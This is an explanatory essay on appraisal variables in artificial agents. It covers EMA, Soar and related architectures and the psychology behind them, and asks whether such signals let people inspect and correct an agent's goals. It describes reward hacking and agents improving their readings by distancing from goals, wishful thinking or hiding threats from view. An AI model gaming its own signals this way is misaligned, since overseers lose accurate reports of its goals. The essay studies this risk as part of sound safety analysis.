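# Emotion-like appraisal signals as a way to inspect and correct an agent's values

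## What is an appraisal variable, and what could it do in an agent?

In the psychology of emotion, an appraisal is an evaluation of whether an event matters to a person's goals, whether it helps or hinders them, and what the person can do about it. Some designers of artificial agents have borrowed this idea and given agents appraisal variables, which are numbers or labels meant to record such evaluations. The agent updates them as events occur. Since these evaluations depend on the agent's goals, the variables might let people inspect what the agent is pursuing and perhaps correct it. But the agent might also start optimising the variables instead of what its designers want.

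Suppose a delivery robot carrying a parcel through an office building finds a door locked, and a panel on its side shows "relevant, unexpected, cannot cope". If the panel is accurate, an observer can tell that the locked door affects one of the robot's goals, that the robot had predicted an open door, and that it has found no way through or around. The observer cannot tell which goal is affected. It could be delivering the parcel, keeping to a schedule or getting back to the charger. The observer also cannot tell whether the locked door helps or hinders that goal, because "relevant" covers both.

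The observer could unlock the door, correct the robot's map, give the robot a way to call reception, or make the delivery count for less. They could also overwrite "cannot cope" with "can cope" in the software. Whether that last change has any effect depends on how the rest of the robot uses the variable, and designers have connected such variables in quite different ways.

### Appraisals in psychology

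*Appraisal theories of emotion* (Moors, Ellsworth and colleagues) traces the modern approach to the psychologists Magda Arnold and Richard Lazarus in the 1960s. It defines appraisal as a process that assesses what the environment means for an individual's well-being, which depends on everything the individual cares about, including needs, attachments, values and current goals. An appraisal therefore carries information about the person as well as the event. Two people with different concerns can appraise the same event differently, and the theory predicts that their emotions will differ accordingly.

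People react to the same event in very different ways. In *The Emotion Process*, Scherer and Moors (2019) describe a survey of more than 3,000 working adults who imagined overhearing two friends say unpleasant things about them. About 43% expected to feel anger, 38% sadness and 24% contempt, while fewer than 1% expected fear (respondents could pick more than one). Appraisal theorists attribute these differences to how people evaluate the remarks, although psychologists dispute whether appraisals cause emotions or only describe them.

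Two versions of the theory matter most for artificial agents. Klaus Scherer's component process model treats appraisal as a series of checks on relevance, implications, coping potential and fit with norms. The OCC model, named after Andrew Ortony, Gerald Clore and Allan Collins, uses only eight appraisal variables. *Modeling Induced Pleasure through Cognitive Appraisal Prediction via Multimodal Fusion* (2026) credits that small number for the model's wide adoption in affective computing, the part of computer science that deals with emotion.

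Four variables come up again and again:

- Goal relevance is how much an event bears on the agent's goals, for better or worse. A locked door on the robot's route has high relevance, and a locked door on another floor has almost none.
- Goal congruence is whether the event helps or hinders those goals. The locked door scores low, and a lift that arrives early scores high.
- Expectedness is how well the event matches what the agent predicted. Novelty and surprise are its opposites.
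- Coping potential, often called control, is how far the agent can change the situation or adjust to it. A robot with a radio link to the lock can change the situation. A robot with permission to leave parcels at reception can adjust.

Theorists have not settled on one list of appraisal variables. Moors and colleagues find substantial agreement on relevance, congruence, coping potential, certainty and agency (who or what caused the event). Scherer's theory includes novelty, but Lazarus's does not. Theorists also disagree about whether a variable like congruence has two values or a continuous range. Scherer and Moors separate general control, built up over many past situations, from control over the situation at hand. A robot that opens 99 doors in 100 has high general control, even when it is facing the one door it cannot open. Someone who reads "cannot cope" on a panel can't tell from those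 words which kind of control the designer computed.

Fear and anger show how a few variables can separate two emotions. The textbook chapter *Cognitive Appraisal Theory* reproduces a table of predicted profiles from a 2005 paper by Sander, Grandjean and Scherer. These are some of its entries for fear and for rage, or "hot" anger:

| Appraisal | Fear | Hot anger |
|---|---|---|
| Suddenness | High | High |
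| Match with expectation | Poor | Poor |
| Effect on goals | Obstructs | Obstructs |
| Cause | Another person or nature | Another person |
| Power to deal with it | Very low | High |
| Ability to adjust | Low | High |

On these predictions, an observer who knew only that an event was sudden, unexpected and obstructive could not tell the two apart. The two differ mostly in coping potential and partly in who is to blame.

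The evidence from people loosely fits this pattern. Yeo and Ong (2024), in *Associations Between Cognitive Appraisals and Emotions*, pooled 251 reports. Fear had a correlation of −0.30 with a sense of personal control and −0.23 with perceived ability to cope, both modest and in the predicted direction. Its correlation with goal congruence was −0.11 and not statistically significant, which is surprising because fear is supposed to involve an obstructed goal. Lerner and Keltner (2001), in *Fear, anger, and risk*, found that fearful people made cautious choices and angry people made risk-seeking ones, and that appraisals of certainty and control accounted for the difference. But Kuppens, Van Mechelen and colleagues, in *The Appraisal Basis of Anger*, found that although blaming someone else is specific to anger, no single appraisal is necessary or sufficient for anger. Scherer and Moors add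 that there is little direct experimental evidence for the intuitive idea that high control leads to attack and low control to avoidance.

So a low reading for coping is weak evidence of fear, even in humans. An engineer can avoid this problem by defining "fear" in the robot as a certain profile of readings, but then an observer who is told that the robot is afraid learns only that its readings fit that profile.

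### The robot as a learner

Many agents with appraisal variables learn by reinforcement, meaning they adjust their behaviour to increase a numerical score. The reward is the score the agent receives at each step. The delivery robot might receive 1 point for each delivery and lose a small fraction of a point for each minute that passes. Value is the total future reward the agent expects from a given state, usually with later reward counting for less. The corridor outside the recipient's office has a high value because the robot is close to making a delivery, even though it earns no points for standing there.

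The temporal-difference error is the gap between the value the agent predicted and its revised estimate one step later. If the robot expects 0.9 points as it approaches the door, then finds the door locked and expects only 0.4, the error is −0.5. The learning algorithm then lowers its estimate for the corridor that led there. This error already looks a little like an emotion. *Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots* (Moerland, Broekens and Jonker, 2017) surveys 52 papers, several of which treat positive errors as happiness and negative ones as unhappiness.

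Intrinsic reward is computed from the agent's own history or model rather than from the task. An example is a bonus for entering a corridor that the robot has not visited recently. Moerland and colleagues discuss appraisals and intrinsic reward together because both are based on general features of experience, like novelty, that do not depend on any particular resource in the world. However, they warn that the two are not synonyms.

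Fitness is the designer's own measure of success, as distinct from the quantities above and the reward the agent is given. For the delivery robot, it might be the number of people who have the right parcel in good condition at the end of the month. That is hard to measure at every step, so the designer will probably reward a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for fitness, such as a barcode scan at the recipient's door. Reward hacking is scoring well on a proxy without doing what the proxy was meant to measure. For example, the robot could scan the parcel at the door and drive away with it still on board.

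### Read-out, modulator, reward term

An appraisal variable is a read-out if observers can see it but neither the agent nor its training uses it. The panel on the delivery robot is a read-out if the software computes "cannot cope" and only displays it. Overwriting the label then changes the panel but not the robot's behaviour. Moerland and colleagues list five functions that emotions have served in learning agents, and a read-out corresponds to the one they call an epiphenomenon, an emotion with no effect on the learning loop. They point out that such a signal can still communicate the agent's state to people, and that researchers have seldom tested whether it does.

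A recent example is the "Insight" signal in *Grounding Insight* (Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens, 2026), which is the average size of the temporal-difference error over the last few steps. It addresses a misunderstanding found in people's descriptions of learning robots. Some people who watched a robot fail repeatedly concluded that it was not learning at all. In a simulated cleaning task on an 8-by-8 grid, with points for removing dirt and penalties for breaking vases, the signal peaked before the agent's score visibly improved. It also continued in fading waves after the agent's behaviour had settled, which showed that the agent was still learning.

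Hilpert and colleagues did not test the signal on human teachers, and they warn that people may trust an emotional display too much. The signal also omits the sign of the error, so a pleasant surprise and an equally large disappointment produce the same reading. That suits its purpose of showing how much the agent is learning, but showing whether an event helped or hindered the agent's goals would require a different variable.

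A modulator changes how the agent learns, attends or explores, but is not itself rewarded. If "cannot cope" makes the delivery robot slow down and try unfamiliar routes, the variable is a modulator, and overwriting it would change what the robot does next. Three of the functions in the survey fit this description. In what Moerland and colleagues call meta-learning, emotion adjusts the settings of the learning algorithm. In one agent, for example, rising fear makes future reward count for less. Emotion can also influence action selection, as when high frustration switches a robot to another behaviour. In the third function, state modification, which fits a little more loosely, the emotion becomes part of the situation the agent responds to. The social robot Maggie, for example, learned separate action values for when it was "afraid".

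A reward term is an appraisal variable added to the reward the agent maximises. The survey calls this reward modification, and appraisal-based agents usually do it by adding a weighted sum of appraisals to the task reward. In 2011, Sequeira and colleagues built an agent with terms for novelty, relevance, valence (how good or bad an event is) and control, and tuned the weights for overall success at the task. The same group later evolved the signals themselves with genetic programming, a method that breeds and selects formulas. *Emotional Preferences as Goal-Priority Regulation* (2026) notes that the evolved signals corresponded to psychological dimensions such as novelty and coping potential. The survey *Intelligent Agents with Emotional Intelligence* (2025) finds that researchers who bring emotional variables into reinforcement learning frequently use them as reward.

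The three terms describe how a design uses a variable, so the same variable can fit all three at once. Its role can also change. For example, a panel reading becomes a reward term if an engineer makes the robot lose points for showing "cannot cope".

### Why the use matters

An agent is directly rewarded for changing an appraisal variable only when the variable is part of its reward. In *A Transdiagnostic Space of Disorder Like Phenotypes in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026), simulated agents have a coping-potential variable, defined as the share of known threats outside the agent's field of view. The experimenters produce an anxiety-like agent by penalising low values of this variable. Taking a threat out of view raises the value, so the penalty gives the agent an incentive to do so whether or not it becomes safer. Whether trained agents act on this incentive is an empirical question.

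A modulator is under weaker and less direct pressure. Suppose the delivery robot slows down whenever its coping reading is low, and slow deliveries receive less reward. Training will then favour behaviour that keeps the reading high, even though the reward function doesn't include it. The pressure is greater if training also shapes how the variable is computed. Moerland and colleagues describe a navigation robot, built by Williams and colleagues in 2015, with two internal nodes trained only to help it navigate. One came to respond to progress and control, and made the robot go faster. The other came to respond to pain and novelty, and slowed it down. The researchers named the nodes "happy" and "fear" only afterwards, so nothing in the training made them match the meanings of those words.

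A read-out is still open to selection by people even if it has a fixed formula and training never uses it. If a company trains twenty versions of the delivery robot and ships the three whose panels show "cannot cope" least often, the shipped robots will have calmer panels than the rest, even though no robot was rewarded for its panel. Some may be calmer because they handle locked doors better, and others because they overestimate what they can handle, but the panel alone isn't enough to tell which.

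### The hopeful case and the worried case

The hopeful case runs roughly as follows.

1. An appraisal evaluates an event against the agent's goals, so the reading depends on those goals and carries information about them.
2. An agent with explicit appraisal variables keeps these evaluations in a few places with familiar names, where an observer can find them without decoding the whole system.
3. If the variables help to produce the agent's behaviour, then a reading reveals part of why the agent acts as it does, and changing the variable changes the action.
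4. An observer could therefore notice a misplaced goal early, for instance when the robot marks a person in the corridor as an obstacle and as nothing else, and could correct it at a known point.

The worried case accepts much of this and adds further premises.

1. Designers care about an appraisal reading because it stands in for something else, such as safety or competence. That makes it a proxy.
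2. When training or selection acts on a proxy, it favours whatever improves the reading, including methods that nobody intended.
3. Agents usually have such methods available. A robot can avoid looking at a problem, stick to easy deliveries, or come to overestimate its own abilities.
4. Adding appraisal variables therefore adds targets for optimisation, and the readings may improve while the behaviour they were meant to track stays the same or gets worse.

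The two cases conflict at the third premise of the hopeful one. Correcting an agent through an appraisal variable requires the variable to influence behaviour, but that influence also lets training for good behaviour change the variable. Such training affects a pure read-out much less, but an observer who sees "cannot cope" on it and wants the robot to act differently has to change something else.

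## How have builders of artificial emotion used appraisals?

In the best-known designs, appraisals inform an observer and also determine what the agent attends to or how it responds. In at least one agent, they served as the reward.

### Emotion as an interrupt

Herbert Simon's *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition* (1967) gave an early account of emotion as a control mechanism. Simon, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, was writing about people, but described them as information processors that can do only a few things at a time. Such a processor can serve many goals by queuing them. It works on one goal until it succeeds, gets a good enough result, or runs out of time or methods, and then starts the next. The queue fails when something can't wait, such as a stone flying towards the person's head.

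Simon's solution was a noticing process that runs more or less continuously alongside the current task. It detects sudden events, bodily needs such as hunger, and alarming associations from memory. When one of these is urgent enough, the process interrupts the current goal and sets another. The person may return to the original goal later or abandon it. Simon held that much of what people call emotional behaviour is this kind of interruption. Interruptions become rarer with practice. A novice cyclist, for example, keeps breaking off a conversation to attend to the road, while a skilled one can do both.

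A delivery robot might have an interrupt that makes it stop delivering and recharge whenever its battery falls below 15%. The process that monitors the battery makes a crude appraisal of relevance and urgency, which acts as a modulator. An observer could learn which needs can override which tasks by reading the list of interrupt conditions, but would learn much less from a light that came on at every interrupt.

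Many later builders gave their agents a component called "emotion". The philosopher Aaron Sloman, who had taken up Simon's idea, thought this was a mistake. Sloman and Croucher (1981) argued in *Why robots will have emotions* that emotions arise from interactions between motives, beliefs and perceptions, so understanding them requires studying the architecture of the whole mind. Sloman (2004) argued again, in *What Are Emotion Theories About?*, that a robot with limited resources in a fast-changing world needs quick mechanisms that can interrupt slower ones, and that any robot with such mechanisms can get into emotional states. He complained that many readers had taken the 1981 paper to mean that intelligence requires emotions. In his view, intelligence requires the mechanisms, and emotional states are a possible side effect that can interfere with sensible decisions.

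*Beyond Shallow Models of Emotion* (Sloman, 2001) criticises programs as shallow when a sub-component tests for the typical conditions of an emotion, sets a variable called "angry" or "frightened", and triggers matching behaviour. Such programs are fine for games and teaching (Sloman wrote one for students, with simulated robots that can be glum, surprised, neutral or happy), but a variable's name is not evidence of what it does. An animal that flees by reflex may look just like one that flees because it understands the threat, and calling both states "fear" hides that difference.

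If Sloman is right, this is a problem for the hopeful case, which assumed that an observer can find an agent's evaluations in a few places with familiar names. If fear is a pattern of interruptions across planning, perception and movement, there is no single variable to read or overwrite. The objection is weaker against narrowly defined variables. Calling a variable "probability that the door is locked" implies far less about the rest of the agent than calling it "frightened", and a developer can check whether it is accurate.

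### EMA: from a causal model to a coping strategy

EMA, short for "Emotion and Adaptation", relies mostly on variables of the narrow kind. Stacy Marsella and Jonathan Gratch built it as a model of human emotion and used it in virtual humans for training people in social skills. In the version that Marsella and Gratch (2009), in *EMA*, describe, it works like this:

1. Perception, planning and other reasoning processes build a "causal interpretation", which is the agent's model of its situation. It holds past events, the current state and possible futures, in the form of propositions ("the agent is injured") and actions with preconditions and effects. Propositions can have utilities, which record how much the agent prefers them to be true or false, and future ones have probabilities.
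2. EMA attaches an appraisal frame to every proposition. The frame holds values for relevance, desirability, likelihood, expectedness, controllability, who is responsible, and whether the outcome might change by itself.
3. The pattern of values in each frame gives it an emotion label and an intensity.
4. The most intense of the recently used frames determines a coping strategy.
5. The strategy changes either the world or the causal interpretation, and EMA appraises the result.

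EMA's appraisals are simple. A proposition is relevant if it has non-zero utility for some agent, or if it could causally affect another proposition that does. To assess controllability, EMA looks for an action the agent could take to bring about or block the outcome. Appraisal only has to match patterns in the causal interpretation, because all the slow processing happens in the reasoning that builds it.

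EMA assigns emotion labels using short rules. An undesirable outcome is labelled "fear" if it is uncertain and "sadness" if it is certain. If somebody else caused it and the agent has some control over it, the label is "anger". Marsella and Gratch describe the labels as mainly a convenience, since the underlying variables determine the response. The labels do have one effect, because EMA adds up the frames under each label to form a mood, which then strengthens other frames with the same label. An agent in a fearful mood will focus on its fears when an event offers equal grounds for fear and hope.

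Marsella and Gratch illustrate the process with an accident in their laboratory. They were filming actors when a pigeon flew in through the window, and within 2.6 seconds one actor had startled, backed away, raised an umbrella to hit the bird, lowered it, and moved to help. In the simulation, an unexplained sound produces surprise, and the agent turns to look. It then infers that the bird may attack. Injury is undesirable, uncertain and hard to prevent, because the bird is too close to hit, so the model labels the injury frame "fear" and the agent runs. Once the agent is far enough away to swing the umbrella, controllability rises, "anger" replaces "fear", and the agent plans to strike. When the bird gets caught in the other actor's hair, the probability of an attack drops to zero and the agent goes to help.

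The simulation is an illustration, not a test, because the modellers wrote the rule that inferred an attack and chose how many milliseconds each action takes. But it does show what an observer could read from EMA, which ties each set of readings to a proposition. The observer would see that *injury* is undesirable, possible and hard to control, whereas the delivery robot's panel did not name the goal at stake.

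### Improving the appraisal without improving the situation

Marsella and Gratch list twelve coping strategies. The table shows seven of them, with examples of what each might mean for a delivery robot at a locked door.

| Strategy | What the agent changes | At the locked door |
|---|---|---|
| Planning and action | The world | Finds another entrance |
| Seeking help | The world, through someone else | Asks reception to open the door |
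| Wishful thinking | Its estimate of how likely an outcome is | Lowers the estimated chance of a late delivery |
| Distancing | The utility of a threatened goal | Makes punctual delivery count for less |
| Resignation | Its intention | Gives up the delivery |
| Suppressing information | What it monitors | Stops checking whether the door has opened |
| Shifting responsibility | Its belief about who is to blame | Blames whoever locked the door |

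EMA gives priority to acting, planning or gathering information when it appraises control as high. When control is low and the situation is unlikely to change by itself, it gives priority to emotion-focused coping, such as wishful thinking or distancing, which works on the agent's own beliefs, desires and intentions. *Evaluating the modeling and use of emotion in virtual humans*, an earlier paper by the same researchers, Gratch and Marsella, includes denial, which lowers the probability the agent assigns to a bad outcome that has not happened yet.

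In EMA, the intensity of a threat depends on its likelihood multiplied by the utility of the threatened goal. Suppose the robot puts the chance of a late delivery at 0.8 and the importance of punctuality at 10, which gives a threat of 8. It can reduce the threat to 2 in three ways. It can find a side entrance that cuts the chance of being late to 0.2, use wishful thinking to cut only its *estimate* of that chance to 0.2, or use distancing to cut the importance of punctuality to 2.5. An observer who saw only the intensity could not tell these cases apart, although in the last two the parcel is as likely to be late as before.

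Marsella and Gratch point out that merely forming an intention can improve a person's emotional state, even if the person never acts on it. A robot could likewise plan to call reception, appraise the door as controllable because it has a plan, and then do nothing.

EMA's designers included these strategies on purpose because people use them, and nobody trained EMA to lower its threat readings, so this isn't reward hacking. But the strategies do show that an agent that can edit its own beliefs and utilities can easily improve its appraisals, which is one premise of the case for worry. Distancing is the most troubling strategy for anyone who wants to correct an agent's values, because it changes the goals themselves. In EMA, at least, the utilities are explicit numbers, so a developer can catch the change by comparing them before and after.

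### Feelings as reward

EMA uses appraisals to choose a response, but not as reward. Robert Marinier, John Laird and Richard Lewis used them as reward in Soar, a general framework for building cognitive agents that also underlies EMA. Moerland and colleagues count a 2008 paper by Marinier and Laird among the core works on emotion in learning agents.

The Soar agent computes appraisals modelled on Scherer's checks, including suddenness, goal relevance, control and conduciveness (the theory's name for goal congruence). Its current appraisals together form its emotion. It also has a mood, which moves towards the current emotion and fades over time, and it combines emotion and mood into what its designers call a feeling. The designers reduced the feeling to a single number, positive if events seemed to favour the agent's goal and negative if they did not. The agent received this number as its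 reward while it learned to get through a maze.

The Soar agent gets constant feedback about whether it seems to be making progress, whereas an agent rewarded only at the exit learns nothing until it stumbles on the exit. But the Soar agent's reward depends on its own judgement of progress. In EMA, a wrong judgement may lead the agent to choose a bad coping strategy, but correcting the belief leads to a new appraisal almost immediately. The Soar agent also learns from the wrong judgement, and the resulting habits remain after someone fixes it, until further training replaces them.

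### Cathexis, Kismet, FLAME and FAtiMA

Juan Velásquez's Cathexis was one of the earliest emotional architectures. According to Moerland and colleagues, it gave the pet robot Yuppy six basic emotions and later formed the basis for Kismet. Gratch and Marsella cite Velásquez's work as an example of models that emphasise drives and bodily effects over reasoning, so it has less of the goal-by-goal appraisal found in EMA.

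Cynthia Breazeal built Kismet, a robot head with an expressive face. It rated events by how good or bad they were, how arousing they were, and whether to approach or withdraw. These ratings helped select its behaviour and facial expression. If someone came too close, Kismet could look displeased and pull back, and the person would tend to give it more room. In this simple case, people responded usefully to an appraisal, but they changed their own behaviour rather than the robot's goals.

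FLAME, by Magy Seif El-Nasr, John Yen and Thomas Ioerger, uses fuzzy logic (rules whose conditions can be partly true) to turn appraisals into emotions. It calculates how desirable an event is from the event's effect on expected future reward, so it can account for indirect consequences. Gratch and Marsella note that this method can represent only a fairly small number of changes in the world and assumes that the agent's goals are fixed. Fixed goals are useful for inspection, because the agent cannot cope with a setback by caring less about the goal affected.

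João Dias and Ana Paiva developed FAtiMA for the characters in *FearNot!*, a program for schoolchildren about bullying. FAtiMA follows the OCC model. Authors write rules for a character's immediate reactions, and the character's hopes and fears depend on how likely its plans are to succeed. Authors also set how easily each emotion starts and how quickly it fades, which gives each character a personality.

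### What the tests measured

Researchers have mostly tested such systems by letting people watch or interact with a character and asking how believable it seemed. Users rated El-Nasr and colleagues' simulated pet, for example, as more believable when it could learn. Gratch and Marsella object that nobody has agreed on what "believable" means. In one health program, viewers found the cartoon animation highly believable even though its designers had deliberately made it unrealistic.

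In 2004, Gratch and Marsella ran a stricter test by comparing EMA's internal variables with human data. They used the Stress and Coping Process Questionnaire, a clinical instrument in which people imagine a stressful episode in three phases and report their emotions, sense of control and coping in each. It comes with a profile of how healthy adults typically respond.

They encoded four episodes. In two, something bad had already happened, such as a friend moving away, but the agent could try to make up for it by joining a club. The chance of success was 66% in the first phase and 33% in the second, and the episode then ended in success or failure. In the other two, somebody else's action threatened a loss. The chance of the loss started at 50%, rose to 75%, and ended at 100% or 0%.

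EMA reproduced seven of the nine trends in the human profile and part of the other two. It produced more sadness over the bad event that had already happened than over the looming loss, the reverse of the human pattern. It also gave the agent no control over the looming loss from the start, while people's sense of control declines over the phases.

This is decent evidence that EMA's appraisals resemble those of an average person, but the researchers had some freedom in encoding the episodes and had to match some of the questionnaire's terms to the nearest EMA variable (they treated "sadness" as "distress", for instance). More importantly, they did not let the coping strategies EMA proposed affect the next phase, so the test left out the loop in which an agent changes its beliefs and then appraises the situation more favourably.

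Matching human behavior can also be the wrong goal for an artificial agent. One of the nine trends was that people with less control do more emotion-focused coping. EMA passed on this trend because, when the chance of success fell to 33%, it proposed caring less about the goal and no longer monitoring it. A test of whether an agent keeps to its designers' goals would have to count that output as a failure.

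Other researchers have measured whether emotion is useful to the agent. Gratch and Marsella mention work by Scheutz in which an emotion process helped simulated agents make better decisions while foraging. Such studies are hard to compare, though. Broekens, in *Reinforcement Learning Models of Emotion*, complains that the field has no shared benchmarks and that researchers keep inventing similar scenarios without replicating each other's results.

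None of these tests measured whether an observer could use appraisals to find a misplaced goal, or could then correct it. EMA would have been convenient for testing this. A researcher could give the agent one wrong utility, show some observers the appraisal frames and others the utilities, and count how many in each group found the mistake and fixed the behaviour.

### What appraisals add when the goals are already explicit

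Appraisals in EMA are easy to read because EMA computes them from goals that a modeller has already written down. The frame for injury shows "undesirable" because the modeller gave injury a large negative utility. An observer who wants to know what the agent values can look at that number directly. EMA is therefore poor evidence that appraisals would be easy to read in agents whose goals are not written down, where an observer would most need help.

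The appraisals still add information to the utilities. They combine utilities with probabilities and plans, and so pick out which of the agent's many preferences matter at the moment. They also show instrumental value. Raising the umbrella has no utility of its own, but EMA appraises it as desirable because it helps the agent avoid injury. An observer could work this out from the causal interpretation, but that would be slow in a large model. Marsella and Gratch also mention an engineering benefit, which is that one set of control rules can coordinate planning, perception and language modules if they all represent their state in terms like "desirable" and "expected".

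Some evidence also suggests that odd appraisals help developers find mistakes. In the pigeon simulation, the agent became "angry" when the bird was hurt, although the actor on the video seemed concerned for it. Marsella and Gratch concluded that EMA needed more emotions directed at others. In the questionnaire study, they traced the model's reading of zero control over the looming loss to a gap in their own encoding, which included no action the agent could take to make the loss less likely. Both examples look much like the inspection that the hopeful case describes. However, the developers already knew how a person would respond, and they could examine every part of the model to find the cause.

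Overwriting the appraisal would not have fixed the problem in either case. EMA continuously recomputes its frames from the causal interpretation, so a developer who changed "no control" to "some control" would soon see the old value return. They would have to add the missing action to change the value permanently.

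## Are appraisals causes of emotion or descriptions of it?

In EMA, appraisals determine how the agent copes because its designers programmed it that way. Psychologists have argued for decades about whether appraisals also determine how people feel and act, or whether people feel and act first and evaluate the event afterwards. The answer affects what designers can expect when they copy appraisals into a machine.

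Suppose two delivery robots both slow down and show "cannot cope" at locked doors. In the first robot, the reading is a modulator that sets its speed. In the second, it is a read-out that comes on whenever a safety routine slows the robot near a closed door. If an engineer changed the reading, only the first robot would speed up, but someone watching from the corridor could not tell which robot that was.

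Psychologists can ask people about their appraisals and emotions. They can also change a situation and hope that the appraisal changes with it, but they usually cannot change only the appraisal.

### How well appraisals tell emotions apart

In 1985, Smith and Ellsworth asked people to recall experiences of 15 emotions and rate each one on a set of proposed dimensions. The ratings varied along six independent dimensions: pleasantness, expected effort, certainty, attention, whether the person or someone else was responsible, and how much circumstances controlled the situation. Parkinson criticizes appraisal theory in *Journeys to the Center of Emotion* but accepts that findings like this are not trivial, because earlier studies had suggested that pleasure and arousal accounted for most of the differences between emotions.

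Scherer (1997), in *Profiles of Emotion-antecedent Appraisal*, reports that Smith and Ellsworth could identify the right emotion out of 15 from the six scores 42% of the time, compared with about 7% for random guessing. In Scherer's own, much larger study, 2,921 students in 37 countries recalled recent episodes of seven emotions and answered eight appraisal questions about each, such as whether they had expected the event and whether it had helped or hindered their goals. The average profiles were similar across six world regions, with a mean correlation of 0.80, but it was 0.71 for Latin America and Africa. All the respondents were students at city universities, which may have hidden some cultural differences.

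Scherer then fitted a statistical classifier to 12,280 of the episodes, using seven of the questions, and tested it on the rest. It identified 39.2% of them correctly, compared with about 14% for random guessing. Its success varied a lot between emotions:

| Actual emotion | Classified correctly | Most common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Joy | 86.0% | Sadness (4.5%) |
| Anger | 46.9% | Sadness (14.3%) |
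| Guilt | 43.4% | Shame (18.6%) |
| Sadness | 40.6% | Anger (16.0%) |
| Shame | 22.6% | Guilt (32.5%) |
| Disgust | 22.4% | Anger (29.5%) |
| Fear | 14.3% | Sadness (26.6%) |

Appraisals carry information about emotions, but the classifier did no better than chance at identifying fear. In an earlier study that Scherer cites, people who read full descriptions of emotional episodes identified 65–70% of the emotions, so the descriptions contained clues that a short list of appraisals leaves out.

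Answers about coping and expectedness differed least from one emotion to the next. The coping result fits poorly with the theory, which uses coping potential to distinguish fear from anger. Scherer suspected that the coping question was partly responsible. It put five answers on one scale, although they are not obviously degrees of the same thing: "powerless", "escape possible", "pretend nothing happened", "no action necessary", and being able to influence the event for the better.

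### Do people remember the event or the word?

Both studies relied on people's recollections. Someone who recalls being angry may answer the question about blame from general knowledge that anger usually involves blaming somebody. The correlation would then reflect what the word "anger" means rather than what happened in the person's mind. Scherer accepts that the answers may partly reflect shared ideas about which appraisals suit which emotions.

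A later study, *Human Emotion Experiences Can Be Predicted on Theoretical Grounds*, tried to reduce this problem by having participants choose an experience and describe it in detail before they picked an emotion word. The appraisals they reported still matched the word's typical meaning very closely. Because participants had just recalled the event, the researchers thought it unlikely that they were answering from the word alone, but could not rule this out.

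Parkinson raises a related problem. People who volunteer an emotional memory for a psychologist tend to choose one in which the emotion was reasonable. When Parkinson asked participants to recall *unreasonable* anger or guilt, they reported lower levels of the appraisals that the theory predicts. In a later diary study, people also blamed others less in their less reasonable episodes of anger. The standard appraisal profile of anger may therefore partly reflect people's choice to report anger they are willing to defend.

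Appraisal theorists can answer that people in the unreasonable cases did blame someone without noticing it, or that they felt frustration and called it anger. Either could be true. But critics can explain away strong correlations between appraisals and emotions by saying they reflect people's beliefs about emotions, and defenders can explain away weak ones by saying people didn't notice their unconscious appraisals. Parkinson points out that to resolve this, researchers would need agreed ways to check measures of unconscious appraisal, which they don't have.

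Shortening the delay addresses at least part of the problem. Nezlek, Vansteelandt and colleagues (2008), in *Appraisal-emotion relationships in daily life*, had 33 people record their appraisals and emotions nine times a day for two weeks. The appraisal-emotion links that the theory predicted were stronger than the others. *The Dynamic Interplay between Appraisal and Core Affect in Daily Life* draws on more than 8,000 momentary reports, in which pleasure had a correlation of 0.49 with goal congruence and 0.26 with the perceived ability to deal with the problem at hand.

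Faulty memory can't easily explain these results. But the same person gave both ratings at the same moment, so the results don't show whether the appraisal or the feeling came first.

### Zajonc, Lazarus and the charge of circularity

Robert Zajonc argued in a 1980 article, whose title included the phrase "Preferences need no inferences", that the feeling often comes first. In *Appraisals are direct, immediate, intuitive, and unwitting…and some are reflective…*, Kappas (2006) describes the article's main claim as that emotion precedes the perceptual and cognitive operations people assume it is based on. On this view, someone could dislike a stranger's face before working out anything about the stranger.

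Lazarus replied that an appraisal need not be a slow or conscious judgement. A quick, primitive perception that something is bad for you also counts. In *Cognition and Motivation in Emotion*, Lazarus (1991) argued that appraisal is both necessary and sufficient for emotion, whereas knowledge is necessary but not sufficient. A person who knows that a door is locked may feel nothing if they don't need to go through it. Kappas thinks that Zajonc's article left many readers with a lasting misunderstanding of what appraisals are. Scherer, whose appraisal checks can run at several levels of the nervous system, considers it moot whether appraisal is "cognitive" at all.

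This answers the objection about speed well, but it makes the theory harder to test. If any fast reaction to something good or bad counts as an appraisal, no fast reaction can be evidence against appraisal theory. Lazarus could also deny that a reaction without an appraisal was a real emotion. Zajonc objected that this is circular if the missing appraisal is the main reason for the denial.

Agnes Moors, a psychologist at KU Leuven, tried to define appraisal more strictly. As Parkinson describes her version, a process counts as appraisal only if it deals with appraisal variables, such as goal congruence, and produces a representation. The second condition excludes reflexes, where the same input always leads to the same response. Parkinson replies that people can still disagree about which variables count as appraisal variables, and that the definition is broad enough to include deliberate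 reasoning about one's own interests.

Another version of the circularity charge is that many theorists treat appraisal as a component of emotion, and it is odd to say that a part causes the whole it belongs to. Ellsworth, in *Appraisal Theory*, credits the psychologist Nico Frijda with the point that even an essential ingredient of an experience is different from a cause of it. Moors avoids the problem by claiming only that appraisal causes the *other* components, namely action tendencies, bodily responses, expressions and feelings. That claim isn't circular, and researchers can test it by changing the appraisal and measuring one of these other components.

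An appraisal still has to be measured separately from the emotion it is supposed to cause, and this can go wrong in practice. Scherer left the question about pleasantness out of the classifier because respondents had probably answered it by saying how they felt, not by evaluating the event, so it seems to have measured the emotion instead of a cause. A robot could have the same fault if an engineer estimated "goal relevance" from how sharply the robot braked. The estimate would match the braking perfectly without explaining why the robot braked.

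### What happens when experimenters change an appraisal

Experiments provide better evidence about causes than questionnaires do. *Appraisals cause experienced emotions* describes an experiment that varied two appraisals: whether an event concerned gaining something pleasant or avoiding something unpleasant, and whether the outcome was certain. Some, but not all, of the predicted effects on joy, relief and hope appeared.

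Scherer and Moors review a series of experiments that come about as close as psychologists can get to overwriting an appraisal. The experimenters lead participants to believe that another person has harmed them, then give them information that excuses that person. This changes the blame but not the harm. Participants become less aggressive after some kinds of excuse but not others.

Changing control has had less consistent effects. In 1976, Donnerstein and Wilson had participants solve maths problems under loud noise, and those with little control over the noise behaved more aggressively than those with a lot. But in experiments on learned helplessness, people and animals that had been unable to stop a series of shocks or loud noises later made less effort. Wortman and Brehm suggested that people fight back after a few failures, while they still expect some control, and give up after many,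 when they expect none. If they are right, lowering a robot's coping reading might not make it more cautious, at least if the robot resembles a person.

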